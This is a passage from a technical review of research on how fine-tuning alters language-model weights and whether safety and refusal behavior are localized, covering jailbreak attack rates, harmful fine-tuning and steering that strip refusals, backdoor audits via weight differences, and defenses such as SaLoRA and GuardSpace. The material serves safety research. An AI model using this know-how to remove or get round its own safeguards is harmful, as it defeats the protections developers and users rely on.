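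Two decompositions can also give the same channel's vectors opposite signs. Combining output directions from one with input directions from the other then reverses the channel. He and Cao's formula for undoing the rotation doesn't align the signs, but their formula for repairing the model does so automatically, so sign flips could cause some of the collapse and recovery.

The 0% result shows only that the model needs matching input and output directions, as any model does. A better test is to undo the rotation on both sides, which puts the new singular values on the old singular vectors. In the 2×2 example, this gives singular values of 1.016 and 0.994 and a matrix very close to the original.

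### The 3% that chance predicts

Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, ran this better test on a model trained with RLVR for more than 3,000 updates, starting from the same distilled 1.5B model that He and Cao examined. Giving the starting model the trained model's singular values barely changed its performance, while giving it the trained model's singular vectors preserved most of the gains from training. The gains in this model therefore depend mainly on the singular vectors.

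That isn't surprising, given how little the singular values changed. If σ lists the singular values after training and σ₀ those before, the team's measure is

ρ = ‖σ − σ₀‖ / ‖W − W₀‖

where the bars stand for size in the same sense as above. Over all the matrices they analyzed, ρ was 0.03. One might conclude that reinforcement learning avoids changing the spectrum, but the team shows that this doesn't follow.

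A matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns has d_out·d_in weights but only q singular values, where q is the smaller of the two dimensions. If a small update points in a random direction, its expected share of squared size in the singular values is

q / (d_out·d_in)

The share of squared size expected by chance is 1/2 for a 2 × 2 matrix but 1/4096 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The attention output matrices in the 1.5B model are 1536 × 1536, so their expected share is 1/1536. Since ρ uses sizes rather than squared sizes, its expected value is the square root of that share, or about 2.6%. The observed 3% is close to what a random update would produce.

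Dividing the actual share by the expected share gives a score, and a score of 1 is what chance would produce. The average scores for the different kinds of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for RLVR and from 89 to 1,364 for the distillation that had produced the starting model. Two 14B models with a common starting point showed the same contrast, with averages of 1.4 to 3.2 for RLVR and 117 to 4,810 for distillation.

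The high scores don't show that SFT teaches skills by adjusting individual channels, because scaling a whole matrix uniformly would also produce high scores. The attention output matrix, which is 5,120 × 5,120 in this model, scores 4,810 out of a possible 5,120, so about 94% of its squared change lies in the singular values. Multiplying a matrix by 1.4 changes only its singular values, so the 14B result looks like the same factor of √2 that appears in He and Cao's measurements. Uniform shrinkage would raise the scores of the other matrices as well. Testing whether SFT uses individual channel strengths would require removing the common factor and then recalculating the score.

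The contrast between the two kinds of training also appears outside DeepSeek's models. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as *ISO*, studied Qwen3-14B-Base after separate SFT and reinforcement learning runs that reached similar math performance. SFT changed the spectrum more and turned the strongest singular directions further. He and Cao, in contrast, conclude that both kinds of training have essentially the same effect on the weights. The conclusions differ partly because He and Cao test whether the ratios are uniform, and ratios of almost exactly 1 throughout also count as uniform.

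### Freezing the spectrum, or training nothing else

Restoring the old singular values removes only about 0.1% of the squared weight change (0.03²), so it would be odd if the gains disappeared. A harder test is to freeze the spectrum from the start and train only the vectors:

W = UΣ₀Vᵀ

After each update, Zhu, Cong and colleagues adjust U and V so that their columns are again perpendicular and of length 1. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on math in this way and averaged its scores on five math tests:

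| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, best learning rate | 28.2% |
| Singular vectors only | 29.4% |
| Singular vectors and singular values | 29.6% |

(In an earlier version of the paper, the vectors-only runs had an unintended learning-rate adjustment. The table uses the corrected results.)

Freezing the singular values evidently doesn't hurt performance here, but it is a mild restriction because it fixes only one number per channel. When the team instead trained only the singular values of a 1.7B model, they found only limited improvement.

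This is direct evidence against the idea that rescaling can match ordinary training, at least on math and when starting from a model without chat training. Its strength depends on the learning rate. AdamW, the training algorithm used here, typically moves each number by at most about the learning rate per update. At the rate of 0.000001 that the team used for the vectors, 400 updates would move a singular value by about 0.0004 at most, which is negligible for most channels. Singular-value-only training has far fewer numbers to move, so a fair test has to include much higher rates. The starting model matters too. SVF began with models that already solved many of the problems, whereas this base model had to more than double its score to match ordinary training.

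### What training does and what would be enough

Zhu, Cong and colleagues also tested whether the weight changes from RLVR stay within the model's existing singular directions. They used a vision-language model trained first on spatial reasoning and then on controlling a robot. For each matrix, they kept the strongest 90% of channels before and after training, then found the best approximation of the new matrix that used only the old input and output directions, with any mixing and rescaling allowed. This left a median of 87% of the change unexplained. Restricting only the output side to its old directions left 45% unexplained, and restricting only the input side left 42%. Keeping the old singular values but allowing new vectors on both sides left 1.8%.

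The 90% cutoff is necessary because a square matrix's full set of singular directions spans the whole space and could explain any change. But the cutoff exaggerates the result. Channels near it have almost equal strengths, so a tiny change in the weights can turn their directions from the kept part into the discarded part. In the 2×2 example, if we keep only the stronger channel, the best mix of the old directions leaves 93% of the change unexplained and the old singular value with new vectors leaves 0.8%, even though the full matrix changed by only 1%. The 87% would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for a random update of the same size.

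Even if the 87% figure didn't have this problem, it wouldn't conflict with the success of tiny adapters such as TinyLoRA, which operates only within the two strongest channels of each matrix. In the earlier three-weight model, which shows a behavior whenever x + y + z = 1, ordinary training from (0, 0, 0) follows the steepest path and ends at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Describing this change with x alone leaves 82% of it unexplained. But training x alone also produces the behavior, ending at (1, 0, 0). Ordinary training changes all three weights because it is unconstrained, even though the behavior requires changing only one.

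Similarly, reinforcement learning leaves singular values nearly unchanged, but this is no evidence that changing them couldn't produce the same behavior. Only experiments that train singular values alone can show whether it could.

### Updates away from the strongest channels

*The Path Not Taken* argues that RLVR also avoids the most influential weights. To find these "principal" weights, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rebuild each matrix using only the components with the largest singular values, then pick the largest entries. In the models they studied, RLVR changed these entries less often than chance would predict.

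Some of this avoidance could come from rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, so a weight has to change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% before its stored value changes. Large weights therefore need larger updates, and principal weights tend to be large. RLVR left between 36% and 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT, but most of those unchanged weights did change at a higher learning rate.

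Experiments that restrict which weights can change provide better evidence. When the team let reinforcement learning change only the principal half of the weights, training progressed more slowly than under any other restriction they tried. Changing only weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, closely matched unrestricted training. In their tests, PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the strongest channels, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates.

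Their explanation is that reinforcement learning takes small steps, and that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers these steps toward directions that preserve the spectrum. Small steps guarantee small changes in the singular values, since no singular value can change by more than the size of the update. But the near-chance scores in *ISO* give no evidence of additional steering toward directions that preserve the spectrum.

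The closest this research comes to alignment training is a pair of Llama-3-8B-Instruct models trained on human preferences, mainly about following instructions. Their spectra also stayed nearly identical to the original model's, and their updates avoided principal weights. It is an open question whether training a model to refuse harmful requests has the same effect.

### One strong channel and a long tail

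One can also apply the SVD to the change itself, ΔW = W_post − W_base. A study from 2025 reported that the strongest channel of ΔW is enough for nearly all of the reasoning gains from RLVR. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examine what the other channels do. Writing ΔW₁ for the strongest channel, they add this to the original weights:

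(‖ΔW‖ / ‖ΔW₁‖) · ΔW₁

The factor in front scales the single channel up to the size of the whole update. The factor is large because the strongest channel holds only a small part of the update's squared size. If it held 4%, the factor would be 5. The team reports that the channel would have too little effect without this scaling. The experiment therefore shows that moving far along one direction is enough to improve reasoning, but it doesn't show that ordinary training gets its gains mainly from that direction.

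Ye's team also applied the idea during training, replacing the accumulated update with its strongest channel every ten steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then earned lower rewards on the training problems but did almost as well on test problems.

The strongest channel preserves other abilities less well. Here are scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, and on MMLU, with the full update and with the strongest channel alone:

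| Model | SafetyBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 77.4% → 73.2% | 74.3% → 71.2% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 82.3% → 78.5% | 78.0% → 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 86.6% → 82.2% | 86.5% → 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 54.9% → 51.1% | 76.6% → 73.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 45.2% → 66.1% | 61.5% → 67.8% |

The Llama model, the one exception, had also gone through two rounds of SFT. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker channels maintain safety and general knowledge. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for the first model, scores 78.3% on SafetyBench without any of these channels. A simpler explanation is that the enlarged channel damages the model generally, which would also explain the lower MMLU scores. Adding a random channel of the same size would test this. In addition, SafetyBench measures a model's knowledge about safety more than its willingness to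 refuse.

The team sees further evidence of structure in the spectrum of ΔW, which has one large singular value followed by a smooth, almost linear decline. Only the large first value suggests structure, because the singular values of a square matrix of random numbers decline in much the same way.

When Ye's team trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same task, its weight change had almost no overlap with the strongest channel from full training. The output directions of the two were closer than their input directions. As with the misaligned personas, different training methods can produce similar behavior through different directions.

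### Intruder dimensions and audits of weight changes

In 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues reported that LoRA can also give the whole matrix strong new singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. They call these vectors intruder dimensions and found that full fine-tuning does not create them. When they changed the singular values of these dimensions after training, they found that the dimensions contribute to a model's forgetting of what it learned in pre-training.

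The matrix from the start of the report shows how an intruder can arise. Its rows are (2, 1) and (−1, −2), and its output directions are (1, −1) and (1, 1), up to length. Adding 10 to the top-left entry, a rank-1 change, makes the strongest output direction roughly (1, −0.1), with a strength of about 12. That direction isn't close to either of the old ones. In a matrix with thousands of dimensions, a new direction can be nearly perpendicular to every old one. Singular-value-only training can't create intruders, because it keeps all the original vectors.

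Because fine-tuning can leave such marks, the SVD of a weight difference may help auditors see what a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan proposed in 2025 to take the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, then monitor the model's activations along these directions. An unusual value can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off, even if the auditor has never seen the trigger or the training data.

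The method needs the original weights, and a uniform rescaling could distort its results. If training multiplies a matrix by 1.4, the difference between the new and original weights contains 0.4 times the original matrix, so its strongest channels may come from pre-training. An auditor can avoid this by estimating the common factor and subtracting the rescaled original instead.

The training method also affects how much of the weight change an audit of the strongest channels captures. A rank-1 adapter puts its entire change to a matrix into one channel, so the audit captures all of it. Reinforcement learning that updates all the weights spreads most of its change over many weak channels, which the audit would leave out.

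## Whether these behaviors have a location in the weights

Researchers can control refusal by changing small parts of a model's weights, but nobody has shown that refusal is located in any one of those parts. Changes of similar size elsewhere in the weights sometimes work nearly as well, and many studies don't include this comparison. Almost all the evidence is about refusal and safety training, with far less on sycophancy, reward hacking and personas.

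### Four requirements

A localization claim for some part of the weights implies four things:

- Sufficiency: changing the part changes the behavior.
- Necessity: the behavior fails without the part.
- Specificity: equally large changes elsewhere don't do the same.
- Separability: the model's other abilities survive the change.

Showing only that some weights are sufficient for a behavior, or only that they are necessary, is weak evidence that the behavior is located there. In the earlier three-weight model, training x alone is sufficient to produce the behavior, but so is training y alone. A model's first layer is necessary for refusal, but deleting it would also stop everything else the model does.

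Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, also test whether safety has a location in the weights by checking if searches that start from different sets of harmful requests all find the same one.

### Singular vectors chosen for safety

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, look for the location among a model's own singular vectors. For each weight matrix, they find the 128 directions in which its outputs are strongest on a safety data set, and another 128 for ordinary instructions. If Π_s and Π_u are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the score of an output singular vector uᵢ is

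scoreᵢ = uᵢᵀΠ_s uᵢ − uᵢᵀΠ_u uᵢ

Each term is the share of the vector's squared length that lies within one set. A vector with shares of 0.9 for safety and 0.8 for ordinary use scores 0.1, while one with shares of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The highest scores therefore go to vectors that matter for safety and little else.

The team then builds a rank-128 adapter from the highest-scoring vectors and their matching input vectors:

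ΔW = U_k diag(σ) V_kᵀ

The strengths σ start at zero, so the first training step can change only them. For that step, the method is singular-value-only fine-tuning of 128 selected channels. Afterward the singular vectors train as well, which brings the total to more than 300 million trained parameters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the change can spread beyond the original channels.

Here are the results with one safety training method. The attack rate is an average over six jailbreak methods and plain harmful requests:

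| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Successful attacks | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 21.1% | 82.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 |
| Random singular vectors | 10.6% | 80.9 |
| Strongest singular vectors | 10.5% | 81.4 |
| Highest safety share, ignoring ordinary use | 10.6% | 81.3 |
| Highest score | 9.7% | 82.2 |

The random vectors are the most informative row. They achieve about two thirds of the improvement in safety over ordinary LoRA, and the selected vectors stop only 12 more attacks in 1,400 attempts. But random vectors recover just a quarter of the lost ability, while the selected ones recover all of it. The experiment is thus better evidence for separability than for specificity. (The paper repeats the comparison with a second training method, but lists identical attack rates for random and strongest vectors in every column, which is probably a copying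 error.)

The choice of vectors also depends on the data. When Gu and colleagues added a second set of harmful requests, only 60% of the selected vectors stayed the same. The new selection worked about as well, with 9.9% of attacks succeeding.

### A low-rank safety subspace

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, make a stronger claim: safety lies in a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general abilities. They first fine-tune a safe model on 500 harmful answers. Reversing the resulting weight change gives a "safety vector" δ, which they use to repair other fine-tuned models:

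W' = W + αPδ

P projects onto the directions in which the safe model's outputs are strongest when it refuses harmful requests. The number of directions kept depends on entropy. A direction that holds a share pᵢ of the outputs' squared size contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, and P keeps the strongest directions until their contributions reach a set fraction of the total. This rule tends to keep more directions than the same cutoff on squared size would. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the first direction holds 70% of the squared size but contributes only 31% of the entropy. At a cutoff of 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of one layer differ by more than 30 percentage points, so P keeps more than 30% of the directions in at least one of them and isn't very low-rank there.

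A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to classify news on data that included harmful examples refused 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The repair raised this to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 85%. With an earlier method that adds the safety vector without the projection, the model refused 51% of the requests and had a classification accuracy of 69%.

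A second test addresses separability more directly. Training the original chat model to resist jailbreaks raised its refusal rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 81% to 92%, but cut its instruction-following score from 81.7% to 35.0%. Adding only the projected part of that weight change to the original model also produced a 92% refusal rate, with an instruction-following score of 81.9%. Most of the loss in instruction following evidently came from parts of the weight change that weren't needed for refusal.

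It is less clear whether it matters which directions P keeps. The team compared P with DARE, which randomly drops individual weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. DARE gave 92% refusals and an instruction score of 45.9%. But the enlargement keeps the change at full strength, while a random projection of the same rank as P might do less damage simply by making the change smaller. Zhou and colleagues don't test such a projection. They also infer from the repair's success that the subspace is stable, without measuring it before and after fine-tuning. In the table above, choosing vectors by their safety share alone, which resembles how P is built, stopped no more attacks than choosing at random and preserved ability only slightly better (81.3 against 80.9).

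### A small group of critical units

According to the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, which Li and Kim (2026) propose in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, safety training mainly teaches a model to make a yes-or-no choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. If so, a small number of units might be enough. A unit here is one internal channel of an attention or MLP block. Its importance on a data set is

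importance = (variance of its activity) × (squared size of its outgoing weights)

Li and Kim calculate this for harmful requests and for ordinary text, and treat units with a much higher safety score as safety-critical. They then remove each group in turn:

| Units removed | Llama-2-7B-Chat: attacks | Ability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: attacks | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 58.3 | 15.5% | 61.2 |
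| Safety-critical (1.3% and 1.4%) | 66.0% | 56.9 | 86.5% | 57.6 |
| Utility-critical (13.3% and 6.8%) | 28.3% | 42.7 | 20.0% | 44.4 |
| Redundant (14.8% and 6.6%) | 14.6% | 55.5 | 12.5% | 60.8 |

This is the best evidence for necessity in the three studies, since removing so few units eliminates most of the models' refusals and lowers their ability scores by only a few points. Specificity is harder to judge because the redundant units are a poor control, as the method picks them for having little effect on anything. Removing a random 1.3% of units would be a better control. The researchers also chose the size of each group based on how its removal affected the scores, so the groups may be less cleanly separated than they appear.

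The units don't account for safety by themselves, either. About 71% of the units in the Llama 2 model contribute to both safety and ordinary use. When Li and Kim fine-tuned this model on harmless instructions, its rate of highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 18.8%. When they froze the safety-critical units and all the shared ones, about 72% of the total, the rate still rose to 9.0%, so a model can evidently lose part of its refusal behavior without any change to these units.

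### Do safety and harm share a subspace?

The most direct challenge comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, who tested five Llama and Qwen models. They took the weight change from each base model to its aligned version and used its strongest output directions as the candidate safety subspace. They also made candidates by training the base models on safe answers only. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on math problems or on harmful answers, and projected these new changes onto the candidate subspace. If U_k contains the k strongest directions, the share of a change Δ that survives is

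‖U_kU_kᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Harmful training did not move the weights along this subspace more than math training did, though it should have if safety were located there. For both kinds of training, the share of the weight change that lay in the subspace grew in proportion to k, just as it did for random subspaces.

The candidate directions did have somewhat more effect on behavior, but this was true for math as well as harm. In the 1B Llama model, harmful training raised a harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a 1-to-5 scale. Keeping only the part of the weight change that lay in the top three quarters of the candidate directions gave a score of 3.66, compared with 3.55 for randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment change and 3.56 for directions from a random matrix. The team concludes that the candidate directions are good for learning in general.

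Training on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples gave similar results in most cases, since math skill and harmfulness rose or fell together. The 7B Qwen model is a partial exception. With only the top quarter of the directions, its harmfulness rose from 1.30 to 1.56, compared with about 1.40 for random directions, while its math accuracy was 75% in all three cases. That could be noise, but we would expect the same pattern if the top directions were at least slightly specific to safety.

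Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the dominant subspaces of the weight changes. All of them overlapped more than chance predicts, but math and harmful training overlapped most. Alignment and harmful training, which push safety in opposite directions, overlapped less. With the candidates made from safe answers, safety training and math overlapped most. Some of this may be because the math and harmful runs start from the same model and use similar fine-tuning, while alignment is a much larger process that starts from a different model.

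The overlap measure would also miss a location as small as a single direction. Suppose two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space share exactly one direction and are otherwise random. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the shared direction adds only about 0.01 to a chance level of 0.024, even though a rank-1 edit along it could control refusal. The study is therefore good evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but weaker evidence against a small one.

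### Do different searches find the same place?

Li, Su and colleagues ran four published methods for finding safety regions on ten sets of harmful requests. The methods look for individual weights, neurons, layers or parts of a LoRA adapter. They couldn't reproduce the layer method's results. For the other three, they measured overlap as the number of components found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell well below that once they removed components that also mattered for ordinary requests.

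They conclude that current methods don't find a stable region, but a ten-way overlap is a demanding measure. If the ten regions are equal in size, an overlap of 0.29 means that between about 31% and 80% of each region is common to all ten. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing common to all ten. The results therefore suggest that the regions share a core of weights and that the rest of each region depends on the data, although the model also uses part of that core for ordinary requests.

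*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) builds a refusal subspace from gradients and finds that its method performs consistently whichever harmful data set it uses. This doesn't settle whether refusal has a location in the weights, because two different subspaces could produce the same performance, as the two selections of singular vectors did in Gu's experiment.

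### What happens when the location is random?

Steering a model along a random direction can also weaken safety. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and setup. If a study reports a 10% rate after steering along a supposed safety direction but has no random control, that direction may therefore have no more effect than a random one.

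Some of these side effects may still pass through the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14B Qwen model toward "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Across models, the damage was related to how much a steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction, and removing the overlapping part reduced it. But this removal doesn't fully restore safety, so other directions explain the rest of the damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead learns a harmful component of the steering vector and removes it, which preserves safety and keeps most of the intended effect.

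In other experiments, a random direction has little effect. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) found that removing one from a 320-billion-parameter model left refusals at 98.7%, against 99.3% before, though the paper warns that a single random draw is only one control. Removing a random direction is also a much smaller change than adding one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4096 of an activation's squared length, while steering can add a vector of any length. A fair control therefore has to match the size of the change as well as its rank.

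In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) confined harmful fine-tuning to a random rank-1 subspace of the weights, and the safeguards failed in every trial. They infer that harmful directions exist throughout weight space. But only the input direction of each weight change was random. Training could choose the output direction, so every run might have used the same refusal direction as its output. The result shows that no particular input direction is needed, but it doesn't show whether a particular output direction is.

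The clearest experiment of this kind, in Wang and Veitch's *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), concerns truthfulness. An earlier study had found that 16 of a 7B model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel parts of its attention layers) were closely linked to truthful answers. Wang and Veitch first used a simple averaging method to push the activations of these heads toward truthfulness. This worked much better than editing random sets of 16 heads (p ≈ 10⁻⁸).

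The advantage disappeared when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edit to the chosen heads was now about as good as fine-tuning all the attention output matrices with rank-1 LoRA, but so were many of the edits to random heads. When they edited single heads picked at random, 5 of the 24 matched the LoRA fine-tuning, and none of those five had looked promising in the original search. The averaging method had made the chosen heads look special because it used the same activation statistics as the search.

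This result comes from one older model and one behavior, so it may not hold for refusal. But much of the evidence on refusal has the same weakness, because a direction computed from refusals will nearly always beat an untrained random one.

Older research on facts similarly found that the best place to change a fact can differ from the place where the model appears to recall it. Researchers can trace recall by garbling the question, then restoring the activations of one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that these tracing results explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer to edit did alone.

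### How both sides can be right

One reason for the disagreement is that a direction in the activations doesn't need a matching location in the weights. A model with 32 layers has 64 matrices that write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. Any of them could push the activations toward refusal. Researchers may therefore be right both that one direction in the activations is important and that many different weight changes lead to it.

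The two sides also measure different weight changes. Zhou's team reverses a short run of harmful training, which mostly affects refusal. Ponkshe's team starts from the whole change made by alignment training, which also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so it isn't surprising that the strongest directions serve general purposes. The training method matters too, even with the same safety data. When Mou and colleagues compared the changes from safety training with the model's existing directions, the similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. A separate safety subspace may therefore be a result of using LoRA.

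The training data can have a similar effect. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces some of the low-rank structure of refusal to safety data in which many answers begin with the same few words. More varied openings can spread refusal over more directions. The number of dimensions also depends on the kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), one dimension was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. Five dimensions weren't enough to control refusals in general, which include declining requests for other reasons. Testing only harmful requests will therefore make refusal look simpler than testing every kind.

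### What a successful small edit adds

A successful small edit shows that such an edit is sufficient to change the behavior, which is the existence claim from the discussion of subspaces. It also rules out the idea that the behavior can change only if weights throughout the model change. If the edit leaves other abilities intact, as several of the refusal edits do, it is also evidence that the behavior is separable from those abilities. That may be enough for someone who wants to adjust a model.

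This evidence does little to show that a particular location in the weights is necessary for these behaviors or specific to them. The rank-1 adapter that made a model misaligned barely used the shared persona direction (cosine 0.04). In the sycophancy experiment, two quite different selections of neurons gave similar results.

An edit's side effects may be better evidence that a behavior has a location than its main effect is. Many edits can make a model refuse, but fewer can do it without changing anything else. In Gu's experiment, the gap between random and selected singular vectors was much smaller on safety than on preserving ability. Changing a single number removed a small model's German, which is persuasive for the same reason, since LoRA removed its French and Spanish along with the German.

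A convincing test would train the best edit of a given size at the proposed location and at many random ones, then compare the behavior and the side effects. Testing whether the location is necessary would require applying the blocking test described earlier to it. For singular-value-only fine-tuning, this would mean training only the strengths of the supposedly safety-critical channels in one run and only those of all the other channels in another. If the second run changed refusal just as cleanly, the supposedly safety-critical channels would be a convenient place to edit refusal, but refusal would not be located there.

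## What follows for tamper resistance

If many small weight changes can remove a safeguard, the safeguard is hard to protect from anyone who controls the weights. Accidental removal is easier to prevent, and several methods keep a model's refusals largely intact during harmless fine-tuning. However, none of the defenses in a broad 2026 comparison withstood a determined attacker. When the danger comes from what a model knows, leaving that knowledge out looks more promising. Nearly all the evidence concerns refusal, and none of it comes from singular-value-only training.

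### The argument from dimension

The inference from dimension to tamper resistance has three premises:

1. Many different small weight changes remove the safeguard.
2. Protecting one direction, or one set of weights, blocks only the changes that pass through it.
3. Some of the remaining changes also remove the safeguard, and an attacker can find one.

Researchers have tested the first premise for refusal in many models, though mostly with calculated or trained directions rather than random ones. The second is true almost by definition, and the third is usually assumed. Wollschläger's team found several directions that control refusal separately, so blocking one leaves others open, but nobody has counted how many routes remain under a given protection.

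The three-weight model from earlier, which shows a behavior whenever x + y + z = 1, illustrates how the third premise can fail. Freezing x doesn't prevent the behavior, because training can still change y or z. In a large model whose solution set is flat and has codimension 100, a defender who froze weights at random would have to freeze all but 99 of them. But if the defender of the three-weight model blocks movement along (1, 1, 1), the sum stays at zero whatever else training does, and the behavior never appears. A low dimension can therefore help a defender who knows exactly what the behavior depends on and can enforce the constraint throughout training, but anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore the constraint.

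A change with few parameters can still take a long time to find, as the search for TinyLoRA's 13 numbers showed. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, which has far more parameters, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri needed only ten harmful examples to raise the success rate of harmful requests to 70.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Data, computing time, skill and access to the weights limit an attacker. The parameter count matters mainly once a change exists, since a small file is easy to copy.

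### Protecting refusal during harmless fine-tuning

Developers often weaken refusal by accident when they fine-tune a chat model for some ordinary purpose. One response is to shield a subspace, so that the new training can't disturb the part of the computation that handles harmful requests. Two methods do this by adding a fixed projection to LoRA, on opposite sides of the adapter:

SaLoRA: W' = W + CAB

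GuardSpace: W' = W + ABP

(Each method also subtracts the adapter's starting value, so that training begins from the original model.)

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on harmful prompts with safe answers and finds the 32 directions in which each layer's output is strongest. C removes these directions from the adapter's output. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts the adapter's input instead. P keeps only input directions that harmful prompts hardly use. For an input x from such a prompt, Px is close to zero, so the layer's output stays almost the same however A and B change. If this holds in every layer, the model's answer to that prompt doesn't change either.

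RefusalGuard, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's method, freezes the weights and trains small edits to the activations. Its loss penalizes any part of an edit that lies in the refusal subspace, which is a softer constraint than a projection.

Here is how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests, before and after training on harmless data. The studies use different requests and judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

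| Method | Model and training data | Before | Ordinary LoRA | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat, general instructions | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| SaLoRA | Mistral-7B-Instruct, general instructions | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B-Chat, grade-school math | 4.4% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, grade-school math | – | 36.0% | 3.5% |

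The protection does little harm to performance on the new task. GuardSpace reached 26.0% on the math problems, compared with 24.6% for LoRA, while RefusalGuard reached 79.3%, compared with 81.0%.

GuardSpace's main result looks much larger, with an average harmful rate of 2.7% over four tasks, against 43.1% for LoRA. But one in ten training examples in those runs was unsafe, so the result applies more to fine-tuning on contaminated data than to accidental safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data.

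An ablation in the same setting, on math, is relevant to the argument about dimension. GuardSpace's second component freezes the parts of each matrix that matter most for harmful prompts and trains only the least relevant ones. Alone, it left the harmful rate at 52.0%, barely below LoRA's 56.0%. The projection alone cut the rate to 5.2%, and the two together cut it to 3.6%. Evidently, the model could still lose refusal in many other ways when the supposedly safety-relevant weights were frozen. The projection prevented most of them by holding the outputs on harmful prompts fixed, whichever weights training changed.

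SaLoRA's projection covers only the kinds of input used to build it. Building it from 220 harmful prompts instead of 120 reduced the share of harmful answers from 24.8% to 4.4%. SaLoRA's main test is fairly easy in this respect, because its prompts come from the same collection as those used to build the projection.

Refusal also erodes slowly under RefusalGuard. Over 1,000 training steps, attack success rose from 7% to 12%, compared with 41% for the same method without the penalty. The refusal subspace moved too, even though the penalty always referred to its original position. A penalty five times as strong held attack success at 7% but lowered the utility score from 77.2% to 74.9%, so some of the erosion probably occurs because the constraint is soft.

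### Why an orthogonal start may not last

In a space with billions of dimensions, an update for an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to any small set of safety-relevant directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this does not guarantee that safety is preserved, because training can turn toward those directions later.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose x matters for the new task and y for safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is zero in y, so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so training begins to change y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t². If the damage to safety is proportional to y², it grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time quadruples y and multiplies the damage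 by 16.

For a full model, the path of the weights early in training is approximately

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component along the safety-relevant directions, Hg may have one.

Springer et al. define those directions with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a small step in each direction changes the model's output probabilities on safety examples. For a small weight change Δ, the damage is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The argument assumes that F is large in only a few directions, that the first step nearly avoids them, and that Hg has at least some minimum component in them. It also assumes that the model already behaves ideally on safety before fine-tuning, although an appendix relaxes this.

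The paper calls the resulting loss of safety inevitable, but the loss follows only if the third condition holds, and the experiments never measure Hg. The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a term in t⁴ minus an error term in t³. Early in training, when t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴, so the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any damage. The two-weight example shows only that the damage can grow with t⁴.

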